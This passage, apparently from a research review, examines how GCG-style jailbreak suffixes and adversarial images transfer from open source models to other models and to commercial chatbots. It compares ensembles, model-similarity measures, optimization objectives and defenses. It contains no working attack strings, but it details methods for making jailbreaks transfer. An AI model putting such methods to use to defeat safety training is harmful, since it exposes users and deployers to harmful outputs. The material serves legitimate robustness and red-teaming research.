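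HarmBench does not show how much the source ensemble contributed to transfer. For a target outside the source set, the fair comparison would be a suffix optimized on one source model and tested on the same target. Mazeika and colleagues did not include this comparison, because GCG and GCG-M both optimize suffixes on the target itself.

### One source against two in AmpleGCG

*AmpleGCG* comes closer to that comparison. Zeyi Liao and Huan Sun searched for a universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, on Vicuna-7B alone, and on both together. They tested the suffixes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was not used in any of the searches and is unrelated to either source model. They counted an answer as harmful only if a refusal-phrase list and a trained classifier agreed. The table shows results for the lowest-loss suffix from each search, then for an attempt ensemble of suffixes saved during the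 search.

| Source models | Suffixes tried per request | On Llama-2-7B-Chat | On Vicuna-7B | On Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 39% | 3% | 34% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0% | 93% (30 requests) | 10% |
| Both | 1 | 12% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 257 | 94% | 19% | 93% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88 | 0% | 100% (30 requests) | 68% |
| Both | 158 | 92% | 99% | 90% |

With one suffix per request, the two-source search reached 67% on Mistral, about twice the rate of the better single source. The 33-point gap is too large to come from the choice of 100 test requests, but it could come from randomness in the search, since each row reports one search and Meade and colleagues saw standard deviations of 20 to 30 points between runs. Mistral is also a lenient target that complied with 46.0% of the plain HarmBench requests. Liao and Sun give no rate without a suffix, so Mistral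 might have answered some of the requests in the 67% anyway.

The joint suffix paid for this on its sources. It worked on 12% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 39% for the suffix optimized on that model alone, and it was weaker on Vicuna-7B too. Wallace and colleagues had seen the same trade-off in 2019. (The Llama 2 figures are low partly by design, because 56 of the 100 test requests were ones on which earlier searches against that model had failed.)

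The advantage of two-source suffixes on Mistral disappeared once the attacker could try many suffixes. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat alone reached 93% with 257 tries, while two-source suffixes reached 90% with 158. The comparison is rough because the numbers of tries differ.

The joint search was also harder to complete. Liao and Sun searched for a separate suffix for each request. When they searched on one model at a time, they found suffixes for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B on 318 requests. Searching on both models at once produced a suffix that worked on both for 186 requests. They suggest that the two models differ too much, despite having the same base.

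They then trained a language model, also called AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes to write new ones for any request. Trained on the two-source suffixes and given 200 tries per request, it reached 98% on Mistral.

For commercial targets, Liao and Sun went back to the 2023 ensemble of two Vicunas and two Guanacos. On 50 requests, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded 6% of the time against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 12% against a January 2024 version, and never against GPT-4. GCG-T had reached 45.6% on the June version in HarmBench. The gap might come from GCG-T's ensemble, which had Llama 2 Chat models in place of the Guanacos, but Liao and Sun also used different requests and added two stricter judges for these tests. Trying 140 saved suffixes per request raised their rates to 28%, 56% and 2%. Their trained generator, with 400 tries per request, reached 80% and 98% on the two GPT-3.5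 versions but only 12% on GPT-4.

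## 2024–2026: Large source ensembles in image attacks

The text searches of 2023 and 2024 used at most four source models, usually built on one or two Meta releases. Researchers who attack image models can use far more, because anyone can download dozens of separately trained classifiers, and all of them accept the same image as input. Their results with larger ensembles seem to conflict. In one group of studies, transfer kept improving as the number of source models grew. In another, an image optimized on eight models worked on all eight but on no model outside the set.

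### From one classifier to 64

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the Liu and Chen of the 2016 ensemble attack) collected 64 classifiers from public software libraries. They optimized targeted adversarial images on random selections of 1 to 64 of these classifiers, then tested the images on seven others with different designs. They used 100 photographs and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). The attack could change each color value of a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

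The results roughly followed the formula

ASR = α log T + C

where T is the number of source models, and α and C are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, every doubling of T adds the same number of points. As an invented example, suppose one source model gives an ASR of 10% and each doubling adds 8 points. Four sources would then give 26%, and 64 would give 58%. The second model adds 8 points by itself, while the 64th adds about 0.2.

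The line fits decently but not tightly, and the average squared errors correspond to typical misses of 5 to 6 percentage points. The trend must also flatten eventually, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the allowed change to 2 levels per color value because the rate otherwise reached 100% too quickly to show a trend. With few source models, the results depended heavily on which ones they drew.

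Using more source models also raised the success rate on classifiers defended with adversarial training by more than 20 points. The six-source targeted attack of 2017 had succeeded on such classifiers less than 1% of the time.

These gains depended on the optimizer. When an attack averages the gradients of many classifiers, the gradients largely cancel out. The average of 30 unrelated vectors of length 1, for example, has a length of only about 0.18. Liu and colleagues found that, for this reason, the older momentum attack's success rate rose only a little with more sources. The linear trend in log T appeared only with methods that reduce the disagreement between the models' gradients.

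### What the theorem covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem that assumes the source models are independent random draws from the same population as the targets. As the number of source models T grows, the image optimized on them approaches the best possible image for the whole population, and its extra loss relative to that image shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For the usual classification loss, the average extra loss is D/(2T), where D is the number of color values in the image.

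The images are 224 by 224 pixels, so D is 150,528. For 64 source models, the formula gives an extra loss of 1,176, while the measured losses were usually between 0 and 10. Bringing the extra loss down to 1 would take about 75,000 source models, so the formula can't describe an experiment of this size. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, which may not be true when the limit on pixel changes stops the optimizer.

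The theorem also does not imply the fitted curve, because a quantity that shrinks like 1/T levels off, while log T keeps growing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sources and targets were all trained on ImageNet, so they were not independent draws. They treat the theorem as a sign of convergence that is not directly linked to the measurements. The logarithmic law is an empirical pattern and may not hold for targets unlike the sources.

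### The 90% figure on GPT-4o

In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders as sources. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and their image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its content. The attack alters a photograph until its embeddings resemble those of a picture of a different object. Liu and colleagues asked commercial chatbots to describe the altered photographs and counted a success if the description mentioned that object.

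The table gives success rates for attacks that could change each color value by up to 16 levels, except in the last column, which gives the average success rate for a limit of 8.

| Target model | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Mean, limit 16 | Mean, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 52% | 91% | 89% | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 55% | 92% | 86% | 97% | 86% | 50% |
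| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 42% | 79% | 74% | 80% | 73% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 50% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 78% | 32% |

The abstract reports a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o, which holds for three of the five objects. Doubling the limit on pixel changes added about 40 points on each model. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of adding CLIP encoders only at the smaller limit, and with a stricter rule that rejected visibly distorted images, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much 12 encoders gain over one. The table also gives no success rate for unaltered photographs, some of which may already show a bird or a ship.

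### Twenty source models for the price of four

Each additional source model makes every step take more time and memory, so most image attacks have used fewer than five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, avoided most of this increase by drawing a new random subset of the source models at every step. An attack that uses 4 of 20 models per step needs about as much time and memory as one that uses the same 4 throughout, but over ten steps it will have used nearly all 20.

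They tested this in untargeted attacks on eight classifiers, four of them defended, and combined it with eight existing ways of improving transfer. These are the averages over all combinations:

| Source models | Relative cost per step | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 1 | 82.4% |
| A random 4 of 20 at each step | 1 | 90.9% |
| All 20 at every step | 5 | 95.2% |

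Rotating the models closed two-thirds of the gap in transfer between 4 and 20 sources without extra computation. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool to 40, transfer kept improving, but more slowly after about 20. In a smaller comparison, attacks using four sources from different families succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 66% to 77% for four sources from a single family, depending on the family.

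### Closed models in 2026

The 2026 attacks on commercial chatbots used only a few encoders. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders to alter photographs so that a chatbot would describe a different, specific picture. The chatbot captioned both the altered photograph and the intended picture, and the attack counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two captions above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

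The attack succeeded on 44.5% of 1,000 image pairs against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With a single encoder, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%, and three earlier attacks also lost most of their success. This is the clearest evidence that several encoders help against closed models, but Yuan and colleagues tested only one of the three encoders alone. One of the others might have been a much better source, just as the Guanaco models might have been better than the Vicunas in 2023.

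The researchers also tested the chatbots with step-by-step reasoning turned on, which changed the success rates by less than 3 points. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning starts, so more reasoning can't repair the error.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, used five encoders, three from CLIP and two from other kinds of model. Their success rate on GPT-5.4 was 60.8%, against 44.5% for Yuan and colleagues. On Claude 4.6 it was 69.2%, below the 76.8% that Yuan and colleagues reported for Opus and the 72.9% for Sonnet. The extra encoders may not be the reason for the gain on GPT-5.4. In a test on 100 pairs, removing the step that selects which internal layers of the encoders to match lowered the rate on that model from 69% to 36%, even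 though the five encoders stayed the same.

The rates also depend on how similar the captions have to be. The scoring instructions describe a score between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject from a different perspective or with missing details. Raising the threshold changes the results a great deal:

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
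| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |

Yuan and colleagues also tested SSA-CWA, the method Liu and colleagues had used, on 100 pairs, and it failed every time on all six closed models. Liu and colleagues had used more encoders and older target models, and their test was easier because a description only had to mention a cat, not match a particular picture.

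### One image for eight vision-language models

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. Most open VLMs consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network, the *connector*, that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for an image that would make such models answer harmful requests. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built themselves.

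They used much the same summed loss as Zou and colleagues, but optimized a single image instead of a suffix. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and useful the answers were, on a scale they converted to 0–1. They dropped two trained classifiers, including the HarmBench judge, because they often disagreed with the classifiers' judgments when they read the answers themselves.

"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" (2024) first optimized images against 30 vision-language models (VLMs), one at a time. Every image jailbroke its source VLM in fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None jailbroke any other VLM, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

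They then made three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimized one image on each. Each image worked on all eight of its source models, including on requests not used in the optimization, but on no VLM outside the ensemble. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. In text attacks, by contrast, Liao and Sun had found that a joint search on two models was much harder to complete than a separate search on each.

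Schaeffer and colleagues found no transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the compute to try more sophisticated attacks. They also say that a different optimization method might have changed their findings.

### Near-copies of the target

The next experiments tested cases where transfer should be easy. Four VLMs started from identical weights, including those of the connector, and differed only in that three had received additional training data. An image optimized on the VLM without the additional data raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the VLM it was optimized on.

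An image optimized on a VLM after one pass through the training data was less effective even on versions of the same model trained for longer. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on a vision-language model (VLM) trained in one stage, with the connector and language model trained together from the start. They found that the image did not transfer to a VLM with the same starting weights that was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then both together.

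They then used these near-copies as source ensembles, treating each of nine closely related VLMs in turn as the target and optimizing on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer rose with each increase and came close to the maximum with eight sources. Each pair consisted of the two VLMs most similar to the target. Adding the six less similar models to that pair still improved transfer, which suggests that the number of sources matters once some of them are very close to the target. The two-stage VLM was again the exception, with no transfer even from eight sources.

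Schaeffer and colleagues say they lack a mathematical definition of "highly similar". Later work on language models has tried to measure the similarity between source and target models directly.

### Misreading a picture and answering a harmful request

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two groups of attacks had different goals. To make a chatbot misread a photograph, the attacker only has to make the encoder's output for that photograph resemble its output for a different picture. The connector and the language model then work normally, and the chatbot describes the wrong thing. Encoders trained on similar pictures learn similar features, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for classifiers, so a change that fools several encoders will often fool another.

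Because no ordinary picture makes a safety-trained model stop refusing, the optimizer has to find an unusual encoder output that does so after passing through a particular connector into a particular language model. The same output may not work on a VLM with a different connector, even if the encoder is identical.

Experiments support parts of this account. Yuan and colleagues report that misreading transfers to closed models and to open models whose encoders come from families other than CLIP. Jailbreak images did not transfer between VLMs that shared an encoder. The two-stage result suggests that the connector matters, because training it alone first changes the starting point for its joint training with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical.

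The rest is inference, because none of these five papers optimized images for both goals on the same models with the same method. The studies also differed in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues used a standard optimizer without the techniques that the other groups added to improve transfer, and they describe no limit on how far the image could change. They also asked one image to work for every request, while the misreading attacks made a new image for each photograph. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. The makers of the commercial chatbots also don't disclose their image encoders, so outsiders can't check how closely those encoders resemble CLIP.

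Earlier papers that Schaeffer and colleagues list give the account some more support. Both papers that made VLMs misclassify pictures reported transfer. Of the four that studied only jailbreaks and drew a conclusion about transfer, one reported it, one had mixed results and two found none. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the positive result, which came from an ensemble of three VLMs. That paper used a list of refusal phrases to judge success and gave no success rates without the attack. For the example it presented as a success, one of the same target models gave an almost identical answer without any image.

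Another explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues is that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix has at most about 10^100 possible values, while one of their images has about 10^2,000,000. The optimizer can therefore find an image that works on eight models at once without finding anything the models have in common. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one, but it can't fully explain the lack of transfer. The attacks by Liu and colleagues transferred even though their 8-level limit still allowed around 10^185,000 altered versions of each photograph.

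An experiment could separate the explanations by using the same optimizer and the same eight VLMs to search for two images, one that all eight describe as a cat and one that makes all eight answer harmful requests. If only the cat image worked on other VLMs, the attack's goal would explain the difference in transfer.

### What the image results predict for suffixes

If suffixes followed the logarithmic law, comparing two source models with four would measure only one doubling, and luck in the choice of models matters most in ensembles that small. A proper test would need ensembles ranging from one model to several dozen, with several random selections of each size, but none of the 2023 and 2024 text experiments came near the 8, 20 or 64 sources used on images. The law also comes from sources with many different designs, so four chat models that descend from two base models may count for little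 more than two.

If suffixes transferred like the jailbreak images in the VLM experiments, a suffix optimized on a large ensemble would work on every source model and their closest relatives but nowhere else. This may seem the better comparison because suffixes and jailbreak images have the same goal, and the results of Meade and colleagues mostly fit it. However, the four-source suffix of Mazeika and colleagues transferred well to unrelated open models. One possible reason is that a suffix reaches the language model as ordinary text, without passing through a connector, and all chat models have learned to read much the same text.

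Large ensembles may be harder to use for text because there are far fewer possible suffixes than images, and each additional source model rules out some of them. GCG already had difficulty finding suffixes that worked on two models at once, so with 64 it might find none. Each step would also take 819,200 model runs with 25 requests and 512 candidate swaps. Using a random four models per step would cut this to 51,200. But image attacks take many small steps whose effects add up, while a token swap chosen for four models could undo what earlier swaps had achieved on the other 60. Yang and colleagues leave uses outside image classification to future work.

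Liu and colleagues also found that the changes to the image looked more like the chosen object as they added source models. When they allowed very large changes, fur appeared if the chosen object was a cat, and antlers if it was a deer. Zou and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when suffixes optimized on several models tended to contain more readable text. If this trend continued with larger ensembles, the suffixes would resemble plain instructions. Any model can understand a plain instruction, but safety training also prepares models to refuse harmful requests that include such instructions.

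## 2024–2026: Which source models help, and whether one is enough

A text search uses few source models, so the choice of each one matters. An attacker could pick sources that resemble the target, differ from one another, or are hard to attack. These criteria can conflict, since models that all resemble the target will also resemble one another. A search on a very resistant model may also find no working suffix. Most of the new evidence comes from attacks on one source model at a time, which show the effect of the source more clearly than the 2023 ensembles did.

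### Comparing models by their neighbors

Schaeffer and colleagues could describe the similarity between models only loosely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) defined it in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, using a measure from earlier research on whether different models come to represent the world in similar ways. The first version of their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), gives the procedure.

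They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbor links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose each prompt has only three neighbors. For a lemon cake recipe, one model's neighbors are requests about bread, pies and cookies, and the other's are about bread, pies and wine. The models share two of the four requests on the combined list, so the score is 0.5. With 100 neighbors per prompt, a score of 0.28 means the models share about 44, and 0.42 means about 59. Two models with unrelated activations would share about one.

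Comparing the activations directly would not work, because two models can compute the same thing with different internal numbers. For example, two networks could both read the numbers a and b and output a. One stores them as (a, b) and outputs the first, while the other stores them as (b, a) and outputs the second. Adding 1 to the first stored number changes the output of only one network, but adding 1 to a in the input changes both outputs. Each input also has the same neighbors in both networks, so the measure gives them a score of 1.

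*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this difference between inputs and internal activations for a simple pair of networks. Consistent with the proof, its attacks on the internal activations of language models jailbroke the model they were made for but did not transfer. A suffix is an input, so differences between models' internal activations do not by themselves stop it from transferring.

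### Similarity and strength across twenty models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. GPT-4o-mini, given a fixed instruction, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The *strength* of a jailbreak on a model is the average of its ten scores. They counted a jailbreak as successful on the target model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher, which is a generous rule.

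They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROC over both directions, with each model serving once as the source and once as the target.

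No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But that group has only six models, three of them Llama models of the same size, so the trend is based on 15 pairs.

The AUROC depends on the order of the jailbreaks, not on how many succeed. With ten jailbreaks, it is 1 whether only the strongest on the source works on the target or all but the weakest do, although the success rate is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. The result therefore helps an attacker decide which jailbreaks to try first on a similar model, but it doesn't show how often they will work.

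The 33 methods include GCG suffixes from earlier studies, but most are role-play, rewording or encoding tricks. In the 2026 version, Angell and colleagues report that prompts that give the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. It isn't obvious whether nonsense suffixes are more like the natural-language attacks or the ciphers.

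### Making a source resemble its target

If similarity causes transfer, making a source model more like its target should make attacks transfer better. Angell and colleagues tested this by distillation. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. The teacher models answered 52,000 instructions, all harmless. To preserve each student's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals.

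Distillation raised the similarity between Gemma and its student from 0.28 to 0.42, and raised it by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. The fixed set of jailbreaks then transferred better from all three students to their teachers. New GCG suffixes optimized on the distilled students also transferred better than suffixes optimized on the students before distillation. Distillation between two models of the same family barely changed their similarity.

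This is experimental support for Zou and colleagues' conjecture that learning from ChatGPT made Vicuna a good source for OpenAI's models, although the test involved neither and covered three pairs with one training setup. The result may also be confounded, because the transfer rate counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the student, and training the student changes which ones those are. If distillation made a student harder to attack, only the most effective jailbreaks would pass the threshold, and the rate could rise even if similarity had no effect. Training the same student for as long on a third model's answers would help to rule this out.

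### Within a family and between families

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how well GCG attacks transfer. They attacked 20 source models separately, using 100 requests for each, and tested the resulting 2,000 prompts on other models. They judged the responses with WildGuard and further checks.

Wertheizer and colleagues mainly measured the similarity between models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), calculated on harmful prompts at the middle layer. CKA starts with a table for each model that records how alike its activations are for every pair of prompts, and it is close to 1 if two models' tables show the same pattern. The researchers then ranked pairs of models by similarity and by transfer rate, and compared the rankings with a correlation that is +1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

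| Similarity measure | Pairs in the same family | Pairs in different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

They write that "higher cross-model representational similarity predicts higher transfer attack success", which is true of pairs of models within a family. Between families, the relationship is reversed for all four measures.

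The negative numbers don't necessarily mean that similarity hurts transfer. Each pair's transfer rate combines both directions, so it depends heavily on how easy the two models are to attack. If the easiest family were also the least similar to the others, the correlation between families would be negative even if similarity helped. The true uncertainty is also larger than the usual significance tests imply, because each model belongs to many pairs and the researchers excluded models they classed as outliers.

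Both studies can be right. Angell and colleagues compared models on harmless prompts, at a later layer, and measured how well the source predicts which attacks succeed. Wertheizer and colleagues used harmful prompts and measured how many attacks succeed. But an attacker who wants a high success rate on a commercial chatbot usually has no open model from the same family, and the CKA results don't support choosing the most similar source in that case.

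An attacker who has a model related to the target can also use it to predict which attacks will transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version of it that the classifiers had not seen. From about the fifteenth layer onward, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. How good that is depends on the share of jailbreaks that transferred, because always predicting the more common outcome would also score 75% if that outcome occurred 75% of the time.

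AnchorRep is mainly a defense. Wertheizer and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that its activations on harmful prompts moved away from those of one fixed "anchor" model. Attacks from the other source models succeeded 36% of the time on the original Mistral 7B and 1.1% of the time on the defended one. The drop to 1.1% is the effect of the defense, so the 36% is the figure that measures how well attacks from these sources transfer to an undefended model.

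That fall does not prove that similarity causes transfer, because the defended models may refuse more robustly. The same training also moved the activations on harmful prompts toward the refusal direction. It reduced the success of attacks optimized directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 tests, and those attacks do not rely on similarity between two models.

### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

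An attacker can also choose among finished suffixes instead of among source models. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models, then tested which measurements predicted whether a suffix would work on a request it was not made for. One was the *push*, which is how far a suffix moves the activations away from the refusal direction. Another was the *orthogonal shift*, which is how far it moves them perpendicular to that direction. They also measured how strongly each request activated the refusal direction without a suffix.

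Push was the most consistent predictor. In tests within a single model, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2, for an otherwise average request and suffix. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and with the other predictors included, it raised the odds on two models and lowered them on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

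When Ball and colleagues moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, and each additional standard deviation of orthogonal shift multiplied them by about 1.7. Requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak. When they moved suffixes from Qwen to Llama, so few attacks succeeded that none of the predictors had a significant effect.

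They also added a reward for push to the GCG loss and tested it on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, the number of successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix (1.4% to 2.1%). At the two highest settings, the number fell below 552. The experiment used only one model, so it does not show that rewarding push on a source model improves transfer to another. An attacker can measure push on a source model with open weights but not on a hosted target.

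### Hard sources

The asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen fits the idea that a suffix that breaks a resistant model will also break weaker ones. But that comparison changed both the source and the target, so the result could also mean that Qwen is simply easy to jailbreak. A proper test would keep the target fixed and change only the source.

Earlier comparisons of source models conflict. Liao and Sun's suffix from the resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat beat their suffix from Vicuna-7B on Mistral, while Robey and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-3.5. Both comparisons used very few searches.

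In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Yang and Zhang who attacked image classifiers with 20 sources) used two resistant source models separately, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They optimized one string on 20 HarmBench requests, repeated each search three times, and tested on the benchmark's 200 standard requests, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. Their string is strictly a prefix, because they placed it before the request. The table shows average success rates for ordinary GCG with minor improvements and for their "guided" objective.

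| Model tested | GCG on Llama 3 | Guided on Llama 3 | GCG on Llama 2 | Guided on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 31.5% | 85.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| The other Llama model | 2.2% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% | 25.3% | 81.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% | 32.3% | 67.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 18.7% | 82.3% |
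| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

On the six targets that both sources share, the guided strings averaged 55% success from Llama 3 and 57% from Llama 2, so the choice of source made little difference. The study didn't test an easy source such as Vicuna, so it can't show that hard sources are better, but a hard source did not guarantee success on other hard models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the success rate on the target is often close to the rate on the source when the target has weaker defenses than the source, and drops sharply when its defenses are as strong or stronger.

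How hard a source model is to attack also depends on the search method. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attacked three undefended models directly with 100 requests each, using GPT-4o as the judge. GCG succeeded on 71% of requests to Vicuna-13B, 28% to Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% to Llama 3 8B. A method that changes the suffix at random and sometimes accepts a worse one succeeded on 77%, 94% and 85%. A rule to pick the hardest source would therefore choose Llama 3 for GCG but Vicuna for the other method.

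These rates don't measure transfer or the effect of the TrapSuffix defense, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt the search for a suffix. With the defense, the average success rate in the same table is about 1%, although the abstract gives it as "below 0.01%". The defended rate also counts a successful attack as a failure if the defender can trace the suffix, so part of the drop comes from a change in scoring.

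These experiments don't test whether varied sources help, because each search used only one model. The main evidence for variety still comes from images, where four sources from different families did somewhat better than four from one family. The AnchorRep results suggest another reason to vary the sources. If similarity is a useful guide mainly within a family, an attacker who doesn't know the target's family would want sources from several families. For GCG, that means handling several tokenizers.

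### A better objective instead of more sources

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes poor transfer to optimized strings that overfit the source model's parameters. Optimizing on several models is meant to prevent this. Other researchers have instead kept a single model and changed the optimization objective.

GCG requires the source model to begin its answer with one exact phrase, although the model might comply just as well in other words. Yang and colleagues argue that this extra requirement steers the search toward suffixes specific to one model and away from those that work on many. In their guided objective, they state the desired opening in the prompt, so the suffix no longer has to produce it unaided, and they stop penalizing small differences later in the opening.

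With Llama 3 as the source, the success rate on the source and the average over the targets both rose by a factor of 2.7. The guided strings may therefore have transferred better simply because they worked better on the source, as Angell and colleagues' results on strength would suggest. With Llama 2 as the source, the source rate rose by a factor of 1.5 and the target average by 2.4, so greater strength on the source can't easily account for the whole gain.

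Most of the improvement came from stating the opening in the prompt. With Llama 3 as the source, that change alone brought the target average to 44.8%. Making only the other change, relaxing the later part of the opening, gave 14.1%, below GCG's 18.4%. Stating the opening adds a plain-English instruction that any chat model can read. The main comparison doesn't include that instruction without an optimized string, so it is unclear how much of the transfer comes from the string.

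The GCG baseline was also weak. The strings GCG optimized on Llama 3 succeeded on 17.8% of requests to Vicuna-7B, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measured 21.5% for the same requests without any added string. Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from comparing against an attack that did no better than the plain request.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds a term to the GCG loss that is meant to switch off the model's refusal mechanism. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 2% to more than 56%. The same suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. The abstract gives no comparable figure for an ensemble.

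The paper's results for ordinary GCG should be read with more caution because they describe the best of many suffixes. The researchers generated 50 suffixes on Llama 2, using one request for each, and the best one worked on 92% of all requests to that model. Some of the 50 worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures show that transferable suffixes exist, but they don't show that a typical search finds one. Someone who has to try all 50 on the target model to find the best one is using feedback from that model.

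The closest comparison between single-source suffixes and an ensemble combines two studies. Yang and colleagues used the same 200 requests and classifier as HarmBench and attacked the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The table compares their single-source results with those of GCG-T, HarmBench's suffix optimized on four models.

| Attack | Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
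| GCG-T | Four | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| GCG | Llama 3 | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| GCG | Llama 2 | 57.3% | 6.7% |
| Guided | Llama 3 | 72.2% | 13.5% |
| Guided | Llama 2 | 80.2% | 16.7% |

On GPT-4 Turbo, the four-source attack succeeded at least three times as often as GCG on one source. The guided objective closed most of that gap, and the remaining 4 points between GCG-T and the guided attack from Llama 2 are little more than one standard error. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, GCG on one source did about as well as the four-source attack, and the guided strings did better. The GPT-3.5 comparison is weaker evidence because HarmBench tested the November 2023 version and Yang and colleagues tested one from January 2024. The studies also used different requests for the search and placed the string in different positions.

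No direct, controlled comparison shows whether one source model with a better objective can replace an ensemble. A fair test would run both objectives on one source model and on an ensemble that includes it, with several searches for each combination and the same targets and judge. It might also show that a better objective and an ensemble work best together. In Liao and Sun's tests, joint searches on two models failed more often than separate searches, and an objective that is easier to satisfy on each model might make joint searches easier. Yang and colleagues ran only single-source searches, so they did not test this.

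## 2026: Ensembles across tokenizers and newer targets

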